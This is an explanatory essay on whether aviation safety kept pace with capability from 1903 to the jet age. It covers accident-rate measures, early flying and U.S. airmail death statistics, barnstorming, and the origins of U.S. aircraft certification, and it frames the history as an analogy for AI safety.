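# Did aviation safety keep pace with aviation capability from 1903 to the jet age, and what does the answer imply for AI?

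## What would it mean for safety to keep pace with capability?

Aviation safety is the work of preventing aircraft accidents and limiting the harm they cause. On 14 December 1903 the Wright brothers' powered aeroplane rose about 15 feet, stalled and crashed into the sand. Three days later, its longest flight of the day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. By the end of 1958 jet airliners were carrying paying passengers across the Atlantic. Did safety keep pace with that growth in capability, trail behind it, or make it possible?

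People ask this today partly because some AI researchers and executives expect AI to become safe as aircraft did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* that airliners took decades to become "super safe" and that AI is in the same situation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in September 2026 that the AI industry should learn from its accidents as American aviation agencies do, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026).

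### What aircraft could do, 1903 to 1958

In this history, capability means both what aircraft could do (their speed, range, load and ability to fly in bad weather) and how much people flew. The early entries in the table come from the historical chronology of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. The speed comparisons come from Lundberg's *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*, a 1962 lecture by the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute.

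| Date | Aircraft or service | Capability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | St. Petersburg–Tampa Airboat Line | First scheduled airline to use aeroplanes; it lasted three months | FAA |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy | First nonstop Atlantic crossing, Newfoundland to Ireland | FAA |
| 1926 | Ford Trimotor | All-metal airliner for 8 passengers, up to 13 in later versions | FAA |
| 1927 | Lindbergh's Ryan monoplane | New York to Paris alone, 3,610 miles in 33 hours 29 minutes (about 108 mph) | FAA |
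| 1925–1950 | Propeller airliners, among them the Douglas DC-3 | Speed rises by 4 to 5 percent a year | Lundberg |
| 1952 | Comet I, the first jet airliner | 60 percent faster than the propeller aircraft then in service | Lundberg |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 230 mph, or 65 percent, faster than long-range propeller airliners | Lundberg |

Lundberg's figures for the 707 imply that airliner speeds jumped from about 350 mph to about 580. Around 1950, airliner speeds had been rising 4 percent a year, and at that rate the same increase would have taken about thirteen years. Military aircraft reached each speed well before civil ones, because manufacturers developed most airliners from military designs.

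The amount of flying grew too. Lundberg's projections imply that by 1962 scheduled airlines were flying roughly 70 billion passenger-miles a year (a passenger-mile is one passenger carried one mile) in the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those states then covered almost the whole world outside the Soviet Union and China. He put growth at about 12 percent a year.

### Ways of counting the danger

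Danger is harder to tabulate because the result depends on the unit. An accident rate is the number of accidents or deaths divided by exposure, which is the amount of flying measured in miles, hours, flights, or years of pilots' working lives. The toll is the total number of deaths in a period, regardless of how much flying there was.

Suppose that an airline makes a thousand flights of 300 miles at 100 mph, and a later airline makes a thousand flights of 1,200 miles at 400 mph. Every flight lasts three hours, and each airline has one fatal crash. Aircraft also grew over these decades, so suppose that each of the earlier airline's flights carries 10 passengers and each of the later airline's carries 80, with every seat full, and that no passenger survives either crash.

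| | 300 miles at 100 mph | 1,200 miles at 400 mph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles flown | 300,000 | 1,200,000 | |
| Hours flown | 3,000 | 3,000 | |
| Fatal crashes per million miles | 3.3 | 0.83 | Four times better |
| Deaths per million passenger-miles | 3.3 | 0.83 | Four times better |
| Fatal crashes per 1,000 hours | 0.33 | 0.33 | None |
| Fatal crashes per 1,000 flights | 1 | 1 | None |
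| Toll | 10 | 80 | Eight times worse |

A passenger runs the same one-in-a-thousand risk per flight in both cases. The whole fourfold gain comes from speed, because the death rate per passenger-mile is roughly the risk per flight divided by the miles per flight. The per-mile rate therefore reflects capability as well as safety, and it improves whenever aircraft fly faster and further, even if takeoffs and landings are no safer. An airline that replaced its propeller aircraft with 707s and kept the same risk per hour would have cut its deaths per passenger-mile by about 39 percent.

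British passenger services went from one fatal accident per half million aircraft-miles in the early 1920s to one per 500 million in the early 1970s, according to *Basic safety concepts* (1977). Higher speeds and longer flights must account for some of that thousandfold gain, which matters for any comparison over a long period.

The per-mile rate is still useful for comparing the risk of a fixed journey. Someone who has to travel 1,200 miles needs four of the slow flights, with a total risk of about four in a thousand, against one in a thousand on the fast aircraft. But faster aircraft also led people to take trips they would not otherwise have taken, and for those trips the per-mile figure overstates how much safer the traveller became.

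Measuring risk per hour instead of per mile removes the effect of speed and can reverse a ranking. Lundberg found that private cars in the United States were more than twice as dangerous as scheduled flying per passenger-mile, but that flying was about two and a half times as dangerous per hour of exposure. The same deaths produce both results because Lundberg assumed average speeds of 220 mph for aircraft and 40 mph for cars, so an hour in the air covered five and a half times the distance. However, an hourly rate treats every hour of flight as equally dangerous, which is wrong if most crashes happen near the ground.

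*Measure for Measure*, by the statistician Arnold Barnett (2007), makes the fullest argument for measuring risk per flight. Barnett compared nine measures in recent use by how well each captures a passenger's chance of being killed. Of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled domestic jet flights in the United States from 1987 to 2006, only one began at cruising altitude. The flights that crashed averaged 626 miles, against about 750 for all such flights. If risk comes mostly from takeoffs and landings, a trip from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is about three times as risky as the nonstop flight. The miles and the hours in the air are nearly the same, so a rate per mile or per hour would miss the difference.

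Barnett's preferred measure is the death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. If there are *N* flights, and *x* is the share of passengers killed on each flight that has a fatal accident, the measure is

$$Q = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k}{N}$$

where *k* is the number of fatal accidents. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1 whether the aircraft was full or half empty, and a crash that kills 3 passengers out of 45 counts as 0.07. This avoids two distortions. A plain count of fatal accidents would double if a year with one crash that killed hundreds gave way to a year with two accidents that killed one passenger each. A plain count of deaths rises with the size of the aircraft, which is awkward for a period in which airliners went from a dozen seats to more than a hundred. On Barnett's measure the risk on domestic jet flights in the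 developed world was about one in a million in the 1960s. The worldwide figure for scheduled flights in 2018–2022 was one in 13.7 million boardings, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*.

The choice of measure matters because the measures don't all move together. Barnett calculated each one for American airlines for every year from 1987 to 2006 and correlated it with death risk per flight (a coefficient of 1 means that two series move together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated). The correlation was 0.57 for deaths per passenger-mile and 0.35 for fatal accidents per flight hour. For all accidents per departure, fatal or not, it was −0.18, so years with higher accident rates tended, weakly, to have a lower risk of death.

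All of this evidence comes from the jet age. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, also found that a nonstop flight's risk was unrelated to the length of its route, but their new data covered 1977 to 1986. It is far from clear that the same held in 1925, when a single engine might fail anywhere along the way and a pilot might meet fog with no means of flying through it. Longer flights were probably more dangerous then. So for the early decades, the per-flight figure, where one exists, has less of an advantage over the hourly one.

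Early flying also killed far more pilots than passengers because it carried few passengers, so the natural unit for its death rate is the pilot-year, one pilot at work for one year. A recruit could use this rate to estimate his chance of being alive in five years, but it doesn't account for how much each pilot flew. If pilots fly twice as many hours a year and each hour becomes half as dangerous, the rate stays the same.

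The toll doesn't account for how much flying takes place. A country that grounds its aircraft has a toll of zero, and a country's toll doubles if its traffic grows a hundredfold while its accident rate falls by a factor of fifty. Lundberg still thought that the toll was what counted. Around 800 passengers a year were dying on scheduled flights in the organization's member states, or about 11 per billion passenger-miles, and he called that risk small enough for any individual to forget. But he argued that the public reacts to the number of crashes in the newspapers and ignores the rate.

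Every rate also depends on which flights it counts. Most long series cover scheduled airlines, which fly published routes and times and which governments regulate most closely. Lundberg noted that charter flying had a considerably worse record. The rate for scheduled airlines can therefore fall without flying in general becoming safer, if riskier flights move to carriers the series leaves out.

### Four tests

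The question of pace breaks into four smaller ones that the historical record can answer:

1. Did the accident rate fall while capability rose?
2. Did the toll fall?
3. Were safeguards in place before a new capability spread, or did they come only after accidents?
4. Did growth in flying follow an advance in safety?

The first question is the easiest to answer yes to, especially per mile, for the reason the worked example gives. A yes means much more if the rate per hour or per flight also fell. Averages can also hide the danger of the newest technology. Lundberg observed that most new aircraft types go through a "learning period" of many years with more accidents than the average, so an industry's overall rate may improve while passengers on its latest aircraft are worse off.

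The second test is hard to pass because the toll is the rate multiplied by the exposure. When traffic grows by 12 percent a year, the rate has to fall by nearly 11 percent a year, halving about every six years, just to keep the number of deaths level. Lundberg calculated that if the rate stayed where it was in 1962, scheduled flying would kill around 30,000 people a year worldwide early in the twenty-first century. He did not think that learning from experience alone could improve safety "even nearly in pace with the expansion of aviation". An industry can fail this test and still serve its passengers well, since the toll may rise only because many more people choose to fly at a lower risk. But the toll measures the total harm, which is what a government or a frightened public is likely to care about.

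The result of the third test depends heavily on the starting date. The United States had its first scheduled airline in 1914, almost thirteen years before its first federal rules for licensing aircraft and pilots took effect on the last day of 1926. But that airline ran for only three months. According to the FAA chronology, year-round scheduled passenger service within the American mainland did not begin until March 1925, twenty-two months before the rules took effect. Measuring from when a capability spreads is fairer, because a single demonstration exposes few people to its risks. It also matters whether the people who wrote a rule foresaw the hazard or learned of it from an accident.

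The fourth test is the hardest to pass. Lundberg had little doubt that civil aviation would have expanded much faster if the accident rate had been a fraction of what it was, and he pointed out that some 75 percent of Americans had never flown. He was well informed, but he offered no measurement of the effect. Traffic also grew because aircraft became faster and cheaper to run, and because the Post Office paid American airlines to carry mail, the industry's major source of income in the 1920s according to the FAA chronology. A safety advance counts as a cause of growth only if it came first and the flying that followed would have been impracticable or impossible to sell without it.

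These tests allow three answers. Safety lagged capability if the safeguards came after the harm, which the third test examines. Safety matched capability if the safeguards kept up with growth, so that the rate fell as aircraft flew faster, further and more often. On a stricter reading, the death toll must not have risen either. Safety enabled capability if the safeguards made the growth possible, which only the fourth test can establish. More than one answer can be true of the same decade. Safety in aircraft design might lag while safety in navigation enabled growth, and a safeguard that arrived late, after a run of deaths, might still have persuaded the public to buy tickets.

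## How dangerous was flying before governments regulated it?

The earliest figures that can be used to calculate an accident rate start in 1908, the year the Wright brothers first flew in public. In January 1914 newspapers printed a cable from Paris with estimates by a Roger de Pagniat of how many airmen had flown in each year up to 1912, how far they had flown and how many people had died. The table draws on two New Zealand papers, the Dominion's *Figures of Flight* (1914) and the Taranaki Daily News' *Aerial Navigation* (1914). The last two columns are ratios calculated from the others.

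| Year | Airmen | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death | Deaths per 1,000 airmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1909 | 50 | 27,500 | 3 | 9,200 | 60 |
| 1910 | 500 | 600,000 | 29 | 20,700 | 58 |
| 1911 | 4,500 | 2,312,000 | 78 | 29,600 | 17 |
| 1912 | up to 5,800 | 12,500,000 | 140 | 89,300 | at least 24 |

Flying became almost ninety times safer per mile between 1908 and 1912, but people flew 12,500 times as far, so annual deaths rose from 1 to 140.

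The ninetyfold figure overstates the improvement, because the 1908 rate rests on a single death. Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge was riding with Orville Wright in a demonstration for the US Army, and died when a propeller broke and the aircraft hit the ground nose first. If the propeller had held, 1908 would have had no deaths and the rate could not have improved. From 1910, the first year with enough deaths for a meaningful rate, the death rate per mile improved about fourfold in two years, while the number of deaths rose almost fivefold.

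The risk to each airman fell steeply until 1911 and then rose. Each mile had become much safer, but the average airman flew at least four times as far in 1912 as in 1911. I put little weight on the exact numbers, because the counts of airmen are obviously rough guesses and some of the dead were passengers. Still, someone who took up flying in 1912 was probably no more likely to survive the year than someone who had started in 1911.

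The death counts used in these estimates agree with other counts. Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge*, a reconstruction of the first fatal crashes, also lists one death in 1908 and three in 1909. An exhibition pilot's 1911 article, which The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself* reprints in part, gave a total of 102 deaths since 1908, including 64 in the first ten months of 1911. At that rate, there would have been 77 deaths in the full year, compared with de Pagniat's count of 78.

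But these counts probably drew on the same press reports, which missed some deaths. Dave Lam's list, Early Aviators' *Aircraft Deaths*, has more than 1,000 names up to August 1914. De Pagniat's total to the end of 1912 is 251. *Death Levies Heavy Toll*, a newspaper item, counted 38 deaths worldwide in the first quarter of 1914, and at that pace the total by August would have been only about 500. Lam includes people on the ground and some war deaths, so the real gap is smaller, but the press may well have missed a third or more of the deaths. The mileage is even less certain, since de Pagniat gave no method for it. The levels in the table could be wrong by a factor of two, but I doubt that the direction is wrong.

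### The French club's figures

The Aero Club of France, a private association of flyers, announced in March 1912 that people had exaggerated the dangers of aviation. It cited a rate of one death per 100,000 kilometres (62,000 miles) flown in 1911, according to the Wairarapa Age's *Aeroplaning* (1912). French pilots had made 13,000 cross-country flights covering 2.6 million kilometres and had spent 30,000 hours in the air.

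Those numbers imply 26 deaths, or about one for every 1,150 hours. They also imply an average speed of 54 mph, up from 37 mph in 1910, so higher speed alone would have cut the death rate per mile by almost a third.

The club's figures fit badly with de Pagniat's. Together they imply that 70 percent of the world's flying in 1911 took place in France, but only a third of the deaths. Flying outside France would then have killed one person per 13,000 miles, almost five times the French rate. That is hard to believe, especially since *Accidents and their Cause*, a chapter from a popular book of the period, calls some French pilots "notoriously reckless". The club may have compared cross-country mileage with only some of the deaths, leaving out people who crashed while training or performing over an airfield. De Pagniat may also have underestimated the miles flown.

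For 1912 the club found one fatal accident per 92,000 miles, close to de Pagniat's 89,300 miles per death. But de Pagniat's figures imply a threefold improvement over 1911, while the club's imply an improvement of at most 50 percent, and probably less, because a fatal accident could kill more than one person.

Insurers, who had money at stake, also thought the risk was falling. *The Risk of Aviation*, a 1914 newspaper article, reported that premiums a year or so earlier had implied odds of about 5 to 1 against an aviator's death. By 1914, the usual premium was 5 percent of the sum insured, or 20 to 1. Premiums include a margin for the insurer, so these figures are upper bounds on the risk that insurers estimated.

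### What killed the early flyers

In at least five of the first ten deaths, part of the aircraft broke in flight. The first was Selfridge's, when a propeller broke. Antonio Fernández, a tailor who had built his own biplane, mended a defective part with twine, and his engine exploded at 1,000 feet. Three others died when the wings of their monoplanes gave way.

The Dominion's *Dangers of Aviation* (1912) summarised an article by the writer John Ledeboer on the weakness of the monoplane. A monoplane's wings joined the body only at their roots, and wires running to a central mast kept them rigid. This was strong enough for ordinary flight, but the load on the wings jumped when a pilot turned sharply or suddenly checked a steep glide near the ground. Constant vibration also made the wires a hazard.

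Others died after losing control at low height, often in a turn. Many of these crashes were probably stalls, in which a wing meets the air too slowly or at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot needs height to recover from a stall, and early flyers had little. Suzanne Bernard, aged 19, was taking the test for her pilot's certificate in March 1912 when her aircraft tilted during a turn and she fell from 200 feet.

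Four of the first ten died at air meets, where pilots competed for prizes in front of paying crowds. Charles Wachter had been flying for two months when he entered the Reims meet of July 1910, where his plane's wings folded. The Wrights formed an exhibition team that year and at first frowned on dangerous stunts, but they gave in to public demand, according to The Henry Ford's *Barnstormers*. Their contract paid pilots $20 a week plus $50 for each day of flying, according to Air & Space's *Ladies and Gentlemen, the Aeroplane*, so a pilot who stayed on the ground lost most of his income. Jeering spectators twice goaded aviators into taking off, according to The New York Times' *Aeroplane Victims Now Number 100* (1911).

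The British pilot Claude Grahame-White thought that the spread of flying had made it more dangerous. The first pilots had built and tested their own machines and checked every part before going up. The next wave bought ready-made aircraft and, in his view, had less of the "saving grace of caution". This is a survivor's account, and the first ten deaths include several pioneers, so I treat it as a plausible partial explanation.

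Ledeboer was more optimistic. He traced every accident to an inexperienced pilot, a weak structure or a faulty design, and he expected all of these to disappear with time. He also argued that builders could get the experience they needed only from flying, so the crashes had taught very valuable lessons. Builders did learn, but sometimes slowly. Léon Delagrange died in January 1910 when the wings of his Blériot monoplane folded, and Hubert Le Blon died in the same way that April. Blériot's company took another two years to change the wing.

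### What clubs and armies did about it

Private clubs supplied most of the early safeguards. National aero clubs gave numbered certificates to pilots who could fly set circuits alone and land close to a mark. The system grew quickly. One French pilot on Lam's list, who died in April 1913, held certificate 1,293. However, the clubs certified pilots and not aircraft, and no national law in Britain or the United States required a certificate, although pilots needed one to enter official competitions. A great many of the pilots on Lam's list held certificates, which is unsurprising because the test covered only whether a pilot could control an aircraft in good conditions.

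In 1912 Britain's Royal Aero Club began investigating fatal crashes and publishing its findings so that other pilots and builders could learn from them. The club had no legal power to compel evidence or ground an aircraft.

Governments could ground their own pilots. In March 1912 the French government grounded Blériot monoplanes after a series of structural failures. Louis Blériot investigated, and the government lifted the ban two weeks later, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1912*. That September two monoplane crashes within a week killed four British army officers, and the War Office forbade army pilots to fly monoplanes. A government committee then concluded that monoplanes were not inherently dangerous and called for stronger bracing and better maintenance. The army lifted its ban early in 1913.

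Both bans were indiscriminate, and both came after people had died from a weakness that had been visible since early 1910. The British ban covered every monoplane, whether or not its wings were weak, which made sense only because there was no agreed way to test how much load a wing could take.

### The airmail, 1918 to 1927

The best-documented flying of the unregulated years was the US Post Office's airmail. Army pilots began the service in May 1918, and the Post Office replaced them with its own civilian pilots that August. They flew open-cockpit biplanes, some war surplus and some specially built, by day and navigated by landmarks.

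Published counts of the dead range from 32 to 43, and much of the difference depends on which people are included. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* names 43 people and gives the date and circumstances of each death. The deaths it lists, by year, are as follows.

| | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 | 1924 | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
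| Pilots | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| Others | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 1 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

The 43 dead were 34 pilots, five mechanics, two helpers, a clerk and a superintendent. The Postal Service's historian also counts 34 pilots killed, out of about 200 who flew the mail, in USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928*. Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* repeats a count of 35 pilots for 1918 to 1926, but the names support only 33 for those years. USPS (2016) gives 32 pilots who died "carrying mail", but at most 29 of the 34 did, because at least five were doing something else, such as testing an engine or practising landings.

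About one in six of the U.S. airmail service's pilots died. In 1919 the service lost one pilot for every 97,493 miles flown, according to USPS's *Sky high* (2018), or one for every 115,000 or so, according to Atlas Obscura. At about 80 mph, that is one pilot death per 1,200 to 1,450 flying hours, compared with the French club's figure of one death per 1,150 hours in 1911. Per hour, flying the mail in 1919 was only slightly safer than flying in France in 1911, although mail pilots flew in much worse weather.

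The service then became more dangerous. In the year to May 1921 it flew about 1.3 million miles and 19 people died, or one per 69,000 miles. The Post Office had just extended the route across the Rocky Mountains to San Francisco. It had also bought a new type of all-metal monoplane, the JL-6, which it discarded after three crashes killed seven people in just over five months. The JL-6 is a small example of the "learning period" that Lundberg saw in most new aircraft types.

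Safety improved a lot after that. No one died between 16 July 1921 and 7 September 1922, nearly fourteen months. This must be the basis for the claim, made in Air & Space Forces Magazine and elsewhere, that the service went a whole year without a fatal accident in 1922. The claim isn't true of the calendar year, because Walter Smith's aircraft stalled after taking off from the Indiana State Fair that September and he died the next day. Six people died in 1923. In 1925 the service flew 2.52 million miles with one fatal accident, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. It flew more than 5 million miles up to the end of 1922, by Time's figures, and about 7 million after that, which works out to one death per 160,000 miles in the first period and one per 580,000 in the second.

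### Why the airmail became safer

Pilots won the first change by striking in July 1919. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, had insisted that they keep to the schedule whatever the weather. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the settlement required the field manager to make a test flight in doubtful weather, or to sit in the mail bin in front of the pilot if the manager couldn't fly. The mail went only if the manager then judged the weather safe. This meant that the manager, who wanted the flight to go, took the same risk as the pilot. The change can't have been enough, because nine of the ten pilots who died in fog, snow, rain or other poor visibility died after the strike.

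The aircraft also improved. The service relied on the de Havilland DH-4, a wartime bomber whose pilot sat between the engine and the mail, where a crash could trap him next to a fire. Nearly twenty major changes, including a rebuilt fuselage, stronger landing gear and a cockpit further back, made it a capable mail carrier, according to Air & Space's *Crash Course*. The changes did not end the danger of fire, which appears in the entries for 18 of the 34 pilots, including some from the mid-1920s. The service added parachutes after a pilot jumped to his death from a burning aircraft in 1919.

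Engines kept failing too. One veteran remembered an even chance of engine failure on any flight. The record suggests a slightly lower rate. The Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants* counts 6,500 forced landings for weather or mechanical trouble in the first five years, and the service made about 23,000 trips by the end of 1922, so roughly one trip in four ended early. Pilots walked away from nearly all of these landings. Their aircraft touched down slowly enough to use a farmer's field, which would be much harder in faster aircraft.

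I think the most important change was probably the decision to fly fewer routes. Will Hays, who became Postmaster General in 1921, recalled in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955) that he cut almost every side route and concentrated on the line from New York to San Francisco. *The Present Status of the Air-Mail Service* (1922) describes this policy as ending "too rapid expansion". As the service became safer, the share of scheduled flying that pilots completed also rose, from about 80 percent to 94 percent. Hays then used the safety record, one death in the last million miles, to persuade the Senate to restore $2 million that the House had cut from the service.

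Cutting routes also meant that the service hired fewer new pilots. USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* gives the dates each pilot joined and left. Matching these with the names of the dead shows that 13 of the 22 pilots who died by the end of 1921 had joined less than six months earlier, including John Charlton, who died after five days. Of the 12 who died later, only 2 were within six months of joining or rejoining, and most had served for about three years. These figures fit the simplest explanation, that new pilots on unfamiliar routes died more often and there were fewer of them after 1921. They don't prove that experience saved lives, because the service hired heavily in 1920 and a larger share of its pilots were new then.

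Lighting came too late to explain the fall in deaths, since the worst years were over before regular night flying began on 1 July 1924. That year the Post Office had floodlights at the landing fields from Chicago to Cheyenne and flashing beacons, visible for up to nine miles, every three miles between them. The lights let pilots fly at night without deaths returning to their earlier level, and a third of the miles flown in 1925 were at night. Before that, trains had carried the mail overnight, so aircraft lost much of their advantage in speed. In this case the safeguard came first and made a new kind of regular service practicable.

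### The itinerant flyers

Outside the Post Office, almost anyone could fly. After the First World War, a pilot could go into business with a surplus Curtiss Jenny biplane for as little as $100, according to Sports Illustrated's *In the 20s stunt flyers had a high old time* (1977). These pilots, known as barnstormers, toured fairs and pastures, performing stunts and selling rides. One took up 980 passengers in a day in Steubenville, Ohio.

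Time's *Dangerous Gypsies* summarised the report for 1922 by the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade body. About 1,200 civilian aircraft were operating in the United States, half of them with established companies that had repair shops, experienced pilots and an inspection system. Those companies had 12 accidents, which injured 7 people. Itinerant pilots had 122 accidents, which injured 100. If the itinerants flew the other 600 aircraft, they had about ten times as many accidents per aircraft as the companies. The Chamber blamed poor equipment and piloting, lack of inspection, and stunts.

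The tenfold difference is per aircraft, so the difference per mile or per flight could be larger or smaller. An itinerant pilot's Jenny might have made dozens of short hops a day, or it might have sat in a barn all winter. The Chamber also had a reason to make the difference look large, because it wanted Congress to regulate flying, which would burden its members' cheapest competitors most. I still doubt that differences in miles or flights alone could explain a tenfold gap. Nobody appears to have counted how many barnstormers died, let alone how far they flew, so their death rate can't be compared with the airmail's.

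Pilots also moved between the two groups, which makes the airmail's record look better than it was. Eddie Gardner, one of the first pilots the Post Office hired, joined the 1919 strike, never got his job back and turned to barnstorming. He died at the Kansas State Fair in 1920 and is not counted among the 43. At least five other former mail pilots died in crashes in 1927 and 1928, two of them together in an attempt to cross the Atlantic and at least two while flying for private mail contractors. Those contractors had taken over all the routes by September 1927, so the Post Office's count leaves out deaths on the routes after that.

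Barnstorming declined in the late 1920s, partly because the government stopped selling surplus Jennys and partly because the Air Commerce Act of 1926 imposed federal rules on pilots and aircraft. British airlines had flown under government rules since 1919. In their first five years they covered 4 million miles and carried nearly 50,000 passengers, six of whom died, according to Hawera Star's *Travel by Air* (1924), or about one passenger death per 670,000 miles. The count leaves out crews, who accounted for most of the deaths on the American mail routes, so it can't show that regulated flying was safer.

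## How did governments decide that an aircraft was fit to fly?

The British rules of 1919 took shape alongside the Paris Convention, the first international treaty on flying, which the Allied powers negotiated at the peace conference after the First World War. The treaty (text in the U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation*, 1919) required any aircraft on an international flight to carry a certificate of airworthiness from its own government, and required the other member states to accept that certificate.

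An annex set out the conditions for a certificate. The design had to meet minimum safety standards, and one aircraft of the type had to pass flying trials, which later copies could skip. Officials had to approve the materials and workmanship of every aircraft, and each one needed suitable instruments. Under later systems, officials still studied a design once and then checked that each copy matched it.

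The annex gave no numbers. A new International Commission for Air Navigation was to set the minimum standards, and until it did, each state could apply its own. According to the UK Government's *Convention for the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1923), the commission amended the annexes on markings, log books, rules of the air and crew licences at its first two sessions, in July and October 1922, but not the one on airworthiness. Governments had promised to accept each other's certificates before agreeing on the standard an aircraft had to meet to get one. International airlines had barely started in 1919, so the requirement for a certificate came early, but the common standard lagged behind the aircraft.

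### Why the American industry asked for rules

The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Johnson (2011) points out in *Taking Off* that before 1926 the federal government had no way of declaring an aircraft airworthy. Some states and cities made their own rules. Watner, in *Chaos in the Air?*, an essay hostile to government regulation, mentions that Los Angeles County issued pilot licences, New York City banned flying below 2,000 feet, and Grand Rapids considered a $10 fine for any pilot who fell out of his aircraft.

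Established companies had the most to gain from a single federal standard. Time remarked, in reporting the industry's 1922 accident figures, that the public seemed to accept every machine as airworthy and every pilot as skilled. A company that paid for inspections therefore won few customers by doing so, and had to compete with pilots who paid for none. Downs adds in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that the young airlines had no liability insurance and faced a sceptical public. A federal certificate would give customers and insurers some basis for telling operators apart. In 1925 Congress let private contractors carry the mail and large investors entered the business, which Downs thinks made some kind of federal regulation inevitable.

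Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors" government regulation. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, traces the remark to a three-sentence reply Hoover sent to a congressman who wanted material for a speech. Lee calls it hyperbole but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules.

People in aviation didn't all want strict rules. In March 1925 the National Aeronautic Association, a flyers' organisation, urged Congress to pass a regulatory bill, according to Aviation Week (1925), then called Aviation. In December the magazine reported that it had recently warned manufacturers and operators in an editorial that strict regulation might seriously affect the growth of commercial flying.

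Downs describes members of Congress who feared giving the Secretary of Commerce too much power, and others who thought the bill took away landowners' rights to the air above their property. Defenders of states' rights objected most, because the House version covered flights within a single state. The barnstormers stood to lose their livelihoods. One of them, Clyde Pangborn, had answered calls for a ban on stunt flying in 1920 by saying from his hospital bed that it was his life and his right to risk it. His argument did not cover paying passengers, although the Gates Flying Circus claimed, based on its own records, to have carried at least 750,000 of them without a serious injury.

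The fight in the House never came, and President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The final compromise required federal licences only for aircraft and pilots in interstate or foreign commerce, so an owner who flew for pleasure could still cross state lines in an aircraft that no official had examined. But everyone who used the federal airways had to obey the traffic rules.

### How a design won approval

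The Commerce Department set up an Aeronautics Branch to run the system. Its first head, William MacCracken, had helped draft the Act and had been general counsel of an airline that carried mail. According to the FAA, the Branch worked out its rules in conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the armed forces and the Post Office. The result was a 45-page booklet with seven pages on airworthiness (Parks, 2011, *The first regulations*).

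Type certificates were optional, but a manufacturer without one had to put every aircraft it built through the full analysis and tests, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*. A company that planned to build many aircraft therefore had a strong reason to apply.

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927), the manufacturer began its application by swearing to a set of drawings, a description of the structure and engine, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. A stress analysis calculates the force on each main part and compares it with the force the part can bear.

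The rules specified those forces as load factors. A load factor is the force on the wings divided by the weight of the aircraft. It is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a level turn with the wings banked at 60 degrees. In the most demanding case, flight with the wings at a steep angle to the air, an aircraft of up to 2,500 pounds had to withstand a load factor of at least 6.5. The wings of a 2,500-pound biplane therefore had to hold 16,250 pounds. Aircraft above 13,500 pounds had to withstand only 4.0, since their pilots had less reason to maneuver them sharply.

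The safety margin is the gap between the greatest load engineers expect in service and the load that would break the structure. The 1927 rules used a single number that included the margin. Current US rules for airliners, which CustomsMobile reprints, separate the limit load, the most the aircraft should ever meet, from the ultimate load, which is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety. The usual figures for airliners became a limit load factor of 2.5 and a factor of safety of 1.5. With those figures, the wings of a 100,000-pound airliner must carry 250,000 pounds without lasting damage and 375,000 pounds without breaking.

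The ultimate load factor in that example is 3.75, slightly below the 1927 figure of 4.0. If the older number meant the breaking load, as it usually did in that period, the required strength of a large aircraft's wings hardly changed in decades. But engineers learned far more about what the loads were. The contents list in *Civil Air Regulation* shows that by 1950 even Part 4a, the code for older types, had a section on the gust speeds that designers had to allow for.

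Other parts of the aircraft had their own tests. The landing gear of the lightest class had to survive a 24-inch drop with a full load. A new type of engine had to run for 50 hours on a test bench, at least five of them at full throttle.

If the paperwork passed, an inspector compared the finished aircraft with the drawings and then watched it fly. One flight lasted half an hour at full load "to determine stability". In another, the pilot flew five figures of eight around two pylons 1,500 feet apart, keeping his height within 200 feet. The applicant supplied the pilot, and the inspector took the controls for as much of the test as he thought necessary.

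These flights barely tested the wings. A light aircraft at 80 mph, making the widest turn the rules allowed, with a radius of 500 feet, reaches a load factor of about 1.3. The required strength was five times that. Approval of the wings depended almost entirely on the signed calculation, so a mistake that got past the Branch's engineers would probably get through the flight test too.

In the last stage, production, the manufacturer filed an affidavit every three months stating how many aircraft it had built and that none differed from the approved design. It could change the design only with the Secretary's approval. An inspector checked each new aircraft against the approved one and had it test-flown before the department licensed it. But the *Air Commerce Act of 1926* let the Secretary accept reports from qualified people who worked for the manufacturers, so the government did not commit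 to inspecting everything itself.

Aircraft built before 1 July 1927 faced easier requirements. They needed no stress analysis, only the figure-of-eight test and an inspector's opinion that their design and workmanship were sound. Here the rule clearly followed existing designs. Many of the first types to get certificates were also already flying, including mail planes and army aircraft from Douglas.

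### A certificate every other day

The Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane, received the first certificate on 29 March 1927, 57 days after its maker applied. John Hosch, the engineer who signed it, had graduated from MIT in 1925. He died the next month after an air accident on duty.

| By | Total certificates | Added since the previous date | Added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
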